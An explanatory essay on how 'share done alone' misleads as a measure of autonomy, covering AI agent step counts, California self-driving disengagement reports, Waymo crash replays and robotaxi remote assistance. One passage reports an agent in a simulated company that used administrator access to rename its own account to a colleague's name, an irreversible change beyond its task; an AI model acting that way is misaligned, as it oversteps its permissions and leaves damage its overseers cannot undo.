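# Why the share of a task an AI agent completes alone misleads as a measure of its capability

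## What the share of a task done alone measures

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human control while it runs. Self-driving cars are a familiar example. AI agents are a newer one, in which a language model plans a job, uses software tools and acts on the results over many steps. Few of these systems do everything without people, so developers, regulators and safety evaluators need a way to state how much they do alone. They often use a fraction. For example, a car might drive 99% of its miles with nobody touching the wheel, or an agent might complete 19 of the 20 steps in a job.

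The share completed alone is the fraction of a task's distance, time or steps that a system handles without human help; the rest is the remainder. The share is easy to collect and compare, but it leaves out factors that determine whether a system with a high share is as close to doing the whole task alone as it seems. Arithmetic is enough to find most of these factors.

### Distance, time and steps

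The share by distance is the miles travelled with no human at the controls, divided by total miles. Much of its appeal for vehicles is that it can be calculated from an odometer and a log of takeovers. A mile of empty motorway counts as much as a mile of roadworks.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, formally defines the share of a task done alone, measured by time, for robots that take instructions from an operator. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person spends instructing the robot. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time the robot then works acceptably before it needs attention again. The robot's attention demand is IE / (IE + NT), and the operator's free time is 1 minus that, which amounts to the share done alone.

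*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an operator who spends 5 minutes entering a route that the robot then drives for an hour. The robot works alone for 60 of the 65 minutes, or about 92% of the time. At half speed, the same robot would take two hours to drive the route, and the operator would still spend 5 minutes entering it. The share would rise to 120 of 125 minutes, or 96%, even though the robot did the same work and finished later. Olsen and Goodrich warn that slowing a robot down lengthens the time a person can leave it alone.

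"Time" can also mean the time a person would need to do the work by hand, which is how the evaluation group METR measures the length of a task. The agent's speed then doesn't affect the share. This definition is usually more useful to whoever has to finish the job.

The share of steps an agent completes depends on what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single step count defines a long task, and that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Suppose an agent takes 80 actions on a 20-step job and a person then does the one step it never managed. The agent did 80 of the 81 actions, or 98.8%, but 19 of the 20 steps the job needed, or 95%. Its share of the actions is higher because its failed attempts are included. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this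 problem by defining a task's length as the fewest effective actions that would complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones under a price limit is then an eight-step task, however many clicks a particular agent makes. Below, "steps" means necessary steps in that sense.

### One step left over

Suppose a task has 20 steps and would take a person 10 hours. An agent does every step but one, and that step takes a person 3 hours.

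The agent completed 95% of the task alone if the share is measured by steps, and 70% if it is measured by human time, because the 19 steps it did would take a person 7 of the task's 10 hours. Those steps would take a person about 22 minutes each, and the remaining one takes about eight times as long. If the agent took 20 minutes and a person then spends three hours on the last step, the agent's share of the elapsed time is 20 minutes out of 200, or 10%, and a faster agent would have a lower share. All three figures correctly describe the same run, which left the task unfinished.

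The unaided completion rate is the fraction of whole tasks that a system finishes correctly with no human help, and this run adds nothing to it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's progress on a task as the fraction of its subgoals that the agent meets, and the progress rate as the average of that fraction over all tasks. Under the paper's strict criterion, a run succeeds only when its progress equals 1. Benchmarks that give partial credit report some version of the progress rate.

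The average share also depends on whether it is taken over tasks or over steps. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, computes the fraction for each episode and then averages, so a short episode counts as much as a long one. If an agent does one step of a two-step task and all of a 20-step task, its share is 75% when averaged by task but 95% (21 of 22) when pooled over the steps.

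The intervention rate counts how often people step in. An intervention is any human action that corrects, redirects or takes over from the system during a task, and the rate is the number of interventions per mile, hour, step or task. In the example it is one per task. It ignores how long each intervention lasts, so it needs a second number before it yields a share:

share by time = 1 − (interventions per hour × average length of an intervention in hours)

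A system that needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes works alone 95% of the time, and so does a system that runs for 19 hours and then needs a person's help for one. The person supervising the first system can do little else, while the person supervising the second is free for 19 hours but must then be available for a full hour. In their list of measures for robot navigation, Steinfeld and colleagues separated the percentage of tasks completed, the number of unplanned interventions per unit of time, the average time an intervention takes, and the ratio of operator time to robot time.

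### From the share to the number of finished tasks

It is tempting to read a 95% share as meaning that the system finishes most of its tasks. It may finish none of them.

If an agent attempts 100 tasks of 20 steps each, a share of 95% means that it failed 100 of the 2,000 steps. If it failed one step in every task, its unaided completion rate is 0%. If it failed all 20 steps in five tasks, it completed the other 95 and the rate is 95%. Any rate in between is also possible. The rate can vary this much even if the agent stops at its first failure. An agent that always stops just before the twentieth step and an agent that fails to start one task in twenty but completes the rest both have a share of 95%, but their completion rates are 0% and 95%.

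The general rule follows from the fact that an unfinished task of n steps contains at least one failed step and at most n. With a share s, the completion rate can therefore be no higher than s and no lower than 1 − n(1 − s), or zero where that expression is negative. For 20-step tasks:

| Share by steps | Lowest completion rate | Rate if failures are independent | Highest completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
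| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 97.5% | 50% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90% | 99.5% |

A very high share narrows the range of possible completion rates, but how high it must be depends on the length of the task. If each task has 100 steps, an agent could do 99% of the steps alone and still finish no task alone, because it could need help with one step in each.

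The middle column of the table assumes, as textbooks usually do, that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. All n steps then succeed with probability pⁿ, and 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run drops to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up, which gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 28 at 97.5% and 69 at 99%. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length. People often cite the formula as a reason for pessimism about agents, but Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from it. When step accuracy is already high, a gain of a point or two looks like stagnation on a short test but greatly increases the length of task an agent can complete.

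The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task, that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all of these assumptions. Wang, Wen and colleagues treat pⁿ only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can push the actual success rate well above or below it. In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when given them one at a time. From that rate, the formula predicts about 35% success on chains of 20, but the model passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of that gap comes from the grading, since the chain test does not recheck every intermediate step. The rest plausibly reflects correlation between steps, since a model that passes the early part of a chain tends to pass the later part.

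Others expect the opposite error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, suggests that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, because most agents are poor at noticing and undoing an early mistake. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a run can contain errors and still pass. The direction of the error also depends on whether p is measured on short tasks or long ones. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a written reasoning stage made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. For such a model, accuracy on short tasks overstates accuracy on long ones. A share measured on long tasks can instead lead the formula to underestimate how many tasks the agent completes, because the failures cluster. Suppose an agent gets 97% of steps right until its first error and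 does worse afterwards, so that its overall share is 95%. It completes 0.97²⁰ of its 20-step tasks, about 54%, while the independence formula applied to its share gives 36%.

### The difficulty of the remainder and the cost of a failure

The share doesn't measure how failures are distributed across tasks or how hard the remaining work is. In the 20-step example, the leftover step took 3 hours. The share by human time would have been 99% if that step had taken 6 minutes and 10% if it had taken 9 hours. The share by steps would have been 95% in each case.

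The work an agent leaves to people is likely to be the hard part. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks also tend to arise when something has already gone wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than average, but long periods of watching the machine have let that skill decay.

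System administrators know a version of this as the "leftover principle". *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how automating the easy cases leaves people with work that is harder and rarer, so they get less practice at it. But it also describes a team that automated most of its machine repairs and found the few remaining jobs easier to think about. The team then realised it could drop the most difficult one, a recovery procedure that put data at risk to avoid a reboot. The work left after automation therefore tends to be harder, but someone has to examine it to find out whether that is true in a particular case.

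The share of a task done alone also doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions (2%), the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and these did the damage. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

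### When the share is a good guide

The share is still useful when the steps of a task are similar, separable and easy to hand over. Suppose a system transcribes scanned letters and passes on any in a language it cannot read, which happens with one letter in 20. The letters are of similar length, the 19 finished ones are usable straight away, and the clerk who takes the twentieth does not need to know anything about the rest. In this case, 95% means that about a twentieth of the typing remains. The share becomes misleading as steps become less similar, less separable or harder to hand over.

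Similarity failed in the 20-step example. Separability fails when later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent makes its only error at step 4 and the remaining 16 steps all use the faulty result. A checker who marks each step on its own terms will still record 95%, though only the first three steps are usable. Economists describe this kind of work with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the model to machines that replace workers task by task. The qualities of the tasks multiply instead of adding up, so one task of zero quality reduces the quality of the whole to zero.

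Handing over a task also takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a person needs half an hour of similar preparation for a leftover step that itself takes half an hour, they spend 1 hour on a 10-hour task. That is 10% of the original work, twice the 5% that a 95% share suggests, even if nobody checks the other 19 steps.

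The order of a task's steps can change how much time AI saves, because neighbouring AI steps can share one check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a worker verifies only the last output of an unbroken run of AI steps. In its four-step example, two steps suit the AI. Each takes 8 units of time by hand, or 6 units to prompt and check an attempt that succeeds 70% of the time. The other two each take 6 units by hand, and the AI succeeds at them only 30% of the time. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan is for a person to do everything, which takes 28 units. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the AI can run them together under a single check, and the total falls to about 24 units, even though half of the steps suit the AI in both cases.

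## Share of distance and miles per disengagement in self-driving tests

In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon University researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan that did most of its own steering. Jochem's account in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) gives the autonomous distance as 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) rounds this to 2,800 of 2,850.

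"Autonomous" here meant only that the computer steered. A program called RALPH used a camera to find the centre of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead, and turned the wheel to stay there. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. If a mile counts only when the computer does all the driving, the share for the trip was 0%.

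Pomerleau and Jochem steered for about 52 miles themselves, on new paving without lane markings, in low sun and in shadows, where the camera presumably lost the cues that RALPH steered by. The total doesn't show whether these were a few long stretches or several hundred short ones. Because nobody could be sure where the next one would come, somebody also had to watch the road for the other 2,797 miles.

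Twenty years later the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York. According to *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015), the car steered itself 99% of the time, and people took over only in very tricky places such as construction zones. That share was less than one percentage point higher than the minivan's, although the Audi also kept to the speed limit by itself, which the minivan could not do.

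By early 2020, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving 1,000 to 2,000 taxi rides a week around Phoenix, and 5% to 10% of them had no human driver, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020). Waymo opened the driverless rides to the general public that October, 25 years after the minivan reached San Diego.

Most of what the taxis had to learn, such as braking, junctions and city traffic, was never part of the 98%, so the 25 years don't measure how long the last 2% took. Pomerleau wasn't misled by the figure, and recalled the team saying in 1995 that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Rare situations did contribute to the delay, though. In Lindahl (2026), *Where autonomous vehicles will go next*, Jochem says the last tiny fraction of unusual cases is often the hardest to learn, citing Pittsburgh residents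 who put chairs in parking spots in winter to save them.

### California's disengagement reports

A share this close to 100% barely changes when the car improves, so an intervention rate became the standard figure for test cars. It came from a rule by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which from 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year.

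The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a detected failure of the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the term meant a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Takeovers for other reasons, such as stopping for lunch, did not count.

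Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 covering the twelve months to the end of November. The report gave the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. For disengagements, it gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated them. Companies did not have to report testing on private tracks, in other states or in simulation. They also did not have to report cars that ran under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). A company's figures could therefore leave out its most mature cars.

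Miles per disengagement is autonomous miles divided by disengagements. In the 2019 reporting year, Waymo drove 1,454,137 miles with 110 disengagements, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. That is one disengagement every 13,219 miles, or 0.076 per 1,000 miles. The earlier figures below come from Bigelow's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (2018) and a Waymo blog post (2019).

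| Reporting year | Waymo's disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.8 | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 0.2 | about 5,000 |
| 2017 | 0.18 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 0.09 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 0.076 | 13,219 |

If every takeover had lasted one mile, Waymo's cars would have driven 99.98% of the distance themselves in 2017 and 99.99% in 2019. The intervention rate more than halved over the same two years, so it is a better measure of progress for a system that already does nearly all the driving.

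Miles per disengagement can mislead too, because it leaves out the miles that people drive from start to finish. Aurora, another developer, drove 39,729 test miles on public roads in 2019, but only 13,429 of them, about a third, autonomously, according to Claims Journal. The Robot Report's table lists Aurora at 95 miles per disengagement, and that number would be the same if people had driven ten times as far. Aurora had people drive the other miles to collect data, not because its cars couldn't handle them, but a reader can't tell that from the ratio.

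### What else changes the number

Miles per disengagement depend heavily on the type of road. Bosch reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles in 2017, about one every 2.4 miles, and told Bigelow that its three cars in California were testing unusual and difficult situations. Mercedes-Benz had an even higher rate, with 842 in 1,088 miles. Yet the consultancy Navigant ranked the partnership of Bosch and Mercedes's parent Daimler third among all developers that year. Waymo's 2019 post described disengagements in new territory as "actually a good thing" because each one uncovers a problem to fix.

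Companies have an incentive to test on easier roads, because doing so can improve their figures. Fenwick (2020), a law firm's commentary, reports that some in the industry accused competitors of choosing easier roads for this reason.

Companies also labelled events differently. The legal definition depends on whether safety "requires" a takeover, and each company judged its own drivers' takeovers. Fenwick found that the Toyota Research Institute described almost all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", a phrase that covers nearly anything, while the Chinese-American developer Pony.ai described each of its own in detail. Changes in testing procedure can also be mistaken for changes in the car. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, went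 from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. Cruise attributed the increase to a mixture of upgrades and revised testing procedures, but readers can't tell from the published totals how much came from each.

Miles per disengagement also depends on the test driver. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) that companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so a cautious driver makes the car look worse. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, worried about the opposite effect. He said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that if a company or the public keeps score by disengagements, drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to act. If that pressure makes them hesitate, the measure is harmful as well as uninformative.

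Small counts also make these figures noisy. Baidu led the 2019 table with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from 206 the year before, but it had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If disengagements occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's true figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. Waymo's interval, based on 110 disengagements, runs from roughly 11,000 to 16,000. Baidu's interval contains all of Waymo's, so the data could not show which was ahead even if both had driven the same streets under the same rules.

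### Cruise's crashes in 2017

The count also gives every disengagement the same weight. Templeton notes that a takeover might have prevented nothing, a clumsy but harmless manoeuvre, a drift out of the lane when nobody was there, or a crash, which could be anything from a scrape to a death.

Cruise's 2017 record shows that miles per disengagement can be a poor measure of safety. Its rate improved thirteenfold, from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the reporting year to one every 5,224 miles in the last three, September to November. But Bigelow found that in both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes, including any in which something hit its cars, than disengagements. Over the whole year, Cruise drove 26% of the state's autonomous test miles and had 21 of the state's 27 reported crashes. It had one crash every 6,270 miles, compared with one every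 88,136 for Waymo.

Cruise at least partly blamed its surroundings, since more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles were in San Francisco. This explanation has some merit, because a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light has had a crash with no disengagement, and its software may have done nothing wrong. Fenwick notes that the self-driving crashes reported in California in the first part of 2020 were almost all of this kind. The crash count doesn't prove that Cruise's cars drove badly, but it does mean that the fall in disengagements can't be read as a fall in danger.

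### The defence of the reports, and their replacement

The reports' defenders mostly accepted these faults but argued that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States, and Bigelow concluded that they were "perhaps the best one we've got". Arizona, Nevada and Michigan also hosted tests but did not require companies to report such figures. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said that only California's rules let the public find out what companies were doing on public roads.

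Some of the companies' complaints also came late. In February 2019 Waymo wrote that a lower disengagement rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, after its rate had improved again, it said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. It explained that it now tested unfinished software in California and ran its finished releases in Phoenix. That is a good reason to distrust the trend, though Waymo seemed less concerned about it when the trend brought favourable headlines. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid and others came across as disingenuous.

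The DMV's releases warned year after year against using disengagement reports to compare companies or to draw broad conclusions about the technology. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) repeats the warning. It also reports that 3.27 million of the 9.07 million test miles in the 2023 reporting year were driven without a safety driver. Nobody in those cars could take the wheel out of caution, so their miles should not be combined in one ratio with miles driven with a safety driver.

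California has now dropped the annual report. The last one, released in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules, which the state adopted on April 28, and the agency's *Order to Adopt* contains their text. Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies must report monthly on each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving.

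Other reports cover what the old count missed. When a driverless test car gets stuck, the company must report how many minutes it stood there before a person drove it, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The data also include miles travelled and crashes. Police can issue notices for traffic violations.

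California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the change by saying that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule's actual wording was narrower. The new wording may be too narrow. Suppose the software is working as designed but misjudges where a cyclist is heading, and the driver grabs the wheel. The old definition counted that as a disengagement because safety required the driver to take over. Under the new one, it depends on whether a bad decision counts as a malfunction. The new definition does include "degraded" performance, but companies could again draw the line in different places.

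### Replaying the takeovers

A more direct way to judge how much a disengagement matters is to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues, all at Waymo, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. Their data also included 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel from January 2019 to September 2020.

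For each disengagement, they gave a simulator the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration when the operator took over, then ran the same software version the car had been using. The simulated car continued for a few seconds. If its path never overlapped the recorded path of another road user, the replay ended there.

An overlap in the replay did not prove that there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a test car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the replay lets the test car slow down while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two cars collide, though a real driver would probably have avoided this. In such cases the researchers replaced the recorded path with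 a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. If the vehicles still touched, the researchers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the replay added 27 that the operators had prevented. In two of the 20, the operator had made the impact milder, so the paper counts the simulated version instead, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated events. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight, five of them simulated, were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. The worst was a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the test car's path.

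Although 99.9% of the disengagements prevented no contact, the few that did mattered a lot. Waymo estimates that without them, there would have been 47 contacts instead of 20. A bare count of disengagements doesn't separate the ones that prevented those 27 contacts from the thousands that made no difference.

The disengagement rate also depends heavily on what counts as a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from autonomous mode, whatever the reason. If 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, and the percentage refers to the same miles, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles in California in the same year, under the narrower legal definition. The roads and the software differed too, but the difference in definitions explains a good deal of the nearly sixtyfold gap.

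The replay has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Its models of other road users produce a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. The models are Waymo's own, so outsiders cannot easily check them. California's new rules require companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts, so companies cannot use a replay to decide which failures to report. The replay also tests only for contact, so a car that would have stopped in the middle of a junction and stayed there passes if nobody runs into it. On a driverless service, that car would need help from a remote worker or a visit from a technician.

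### Crash rates and the rule of three

Without a driver on board, there are no takeovers to replay, so the natural comparison is with human crash rates. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. They found no reported injuries and two collisions serious enough for a national crash database, which requires a police report and at least one towed vehicle. They also found 18 minor contacts.

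Waymo's cars drove a million miles without an injury. Templeton's rough figure for human drivers is one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million miles would pass without an injury about half the time, so the result could not distinguish Waymo's cars from average drivers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, had more miles to work with and could make a firmer comparison. They compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. This is much better evidence of safety than any disengagement rate, because it measures harm directly and no safety driver was there to prevent it. The distance is still too short to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Templeton puts the human rate at one death every 80 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one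 death over 56.7 million miles.

The number of miles needed follows from a piece of statistics called the rule of three. Suppose a car has a constant probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and drives n miles without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

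If no events occur in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate p is at most about 3/n. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. The figure of 3/n relies on ln(1 − p) being almost exactly −p when p is small.

A record with no failures is weak evidence when it covers too few miles. Tesla reported 12.2 autonomous miles in California in 2019 and no disengagements, which makes its miles per disengagement infinite on paper. By the rule of three, its cars might have needed a takeover every four miles. If test cars drove nine million miles without a death, about the yearly total for all companies in California combined, their death rate could still be as high as one per 3 million miles, about 27 times Templeton's figure for human drivers.

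Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, so the cars would have to run equally safe software on similar roads the whole time.

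## Share of time under remote assistance in driverless taxis

Driverless taxis still get help from people over a mobile network, which the industry calls remote assistance. When the software can't resolve a situation, such as a lane that may be closed, it sends a request to an office where workers can view the scene through the car's sensors. A worker answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the software decides whether to act on the advice. Until the answer comes, the car continues if it can and otherwise waits.

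In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance. Most American operators say they don't do this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot control a truck, and that the truck pulls over safely if nobody answers. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company has never used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

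### Cruise's 2% to 4%

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars were "being remotely assisted (RA) 2-4% of the time on average" in complex cities. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his comment and a CNBC report in which a Cruise spokesperson said the cars received help every four to five miles.

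One figure makes the cars sound almost independent and the other makes them sound closely supervised, but they can describe the same fleet. Suppose the cars average 12 mph in city traffic, so that a mile takes five minutes. The average session must then last this long:

| Distance between sessions | Session length if help takes 2% of the time | Session length if help takes 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
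| 2.5 miles | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 miles | 24 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5 miles | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

Both of Cruise's own figures are therefore right if a typical session lasted between about 25 seconds and a minute.

Vogt wrote that the cars often opened a remote assistance session before it was certain that they needed help, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked. Others were quick requests for permission to proceed, and a few involved guiding the car through something tricky. A person must therefore have changed what a car did less often than once every four or five miles, but Cruise didn't say how much less often.

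Cruise had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each session had occupied an assistant for its full length, cars that needed help 2% to 4% of the time would have kept each assistant busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. Vogt said Cruise deliberately overstaffed the job because requests came in local bursts.

### A failure with no request for help

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards, and the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission includes a technical reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

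Exponent found that the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. A software error caused the dragging. Just before contact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the collision detection system misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't recognize this as a place to stop.

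The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her and started moving again almost immediately. It reached 7.7 mph before stopping again 8.8 seconds after the impact, and it stopped then only because the software detected one wheel turning differently from the others. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking first.

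Cruise's spokesperson told CNBC that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, but a worker who took three seconds would have found this car already moving. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote worker saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. In notes for a meeting the next morning, a Cruise manager attributed the label "minor collision" to the remote assistance team. Exponent, which examined the car's data frame by frame, instead attributed the wrong classification to the software, an account that fits the timing better.

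The crash had no visible effect on the 2% to 4% of time that cars spent under remote assistance. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, or over 400,000 hours at 12 mph. Even if someone had been helping for all 8.8 seconds, the share of time under assistance would have risen by less than a millionth of a percentage point. The software chose the manoeuvre without advice, so those seconds count as time the car drove alone.

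Time under assistance can reflect only the difficulties that the software detects. Cruise could have reduced its figure by making the cars request help less readily, and a car that never requested help would have scored 100% alone. The fault affected more than one vehicle. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars because it could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

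A driverless taxi that asks for remote help can still make a mistake. The operators told Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice, but his office's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The request would have added a few seconds to the time under assistance whether the answer was right or wrong.

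### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo has never published a percentage like Cruise's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) instead reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. All agents take the next request from a common pool rather than watching particular cars.

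Human Progress argued that 70 agents could cover 3,000 cars only if the system handled the vast majority of driving situations without human input. That is a fair reading of the average, and the figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of time Waymo's cars spend under assistance. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, so at an average speed of 12 mph, about 2,000 cars would be on the road at once. If all 70 agents were each helping one car at all times, 3.5% of those cars would be under assistance. At an average speed of 20 mph, the limit would be about 6%. The true share is presumably well below either figure, since agents also check whether cabins are clean, deal with the aftermath of crashes and spend some time waiting for work.

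All seven companies that Markey wrote to refused to reveal how often people help their cars. Waymo called the number a trade secret. It also said the raw count was not "material to understanding" the system's performance, because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility objected that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. This objection has some merit, since Cruise counted answered and unanswered sessions together, but a regulator could address it by defining an answered request and requiring every company to count those.

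### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction for the reply. This caused few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions in traffic that was already bad. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

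In a filing to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, nearly two per car. Waymo cautioned that not all of these were at dark signals and some were ordinary waits in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

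The cars did well by the share of junctions they crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The city estimated from Waymo's percentages that people retrieved at most 64 cars. Even if all 64 had failed at a dark signal, the fleet would have completed 99% of its crossings.

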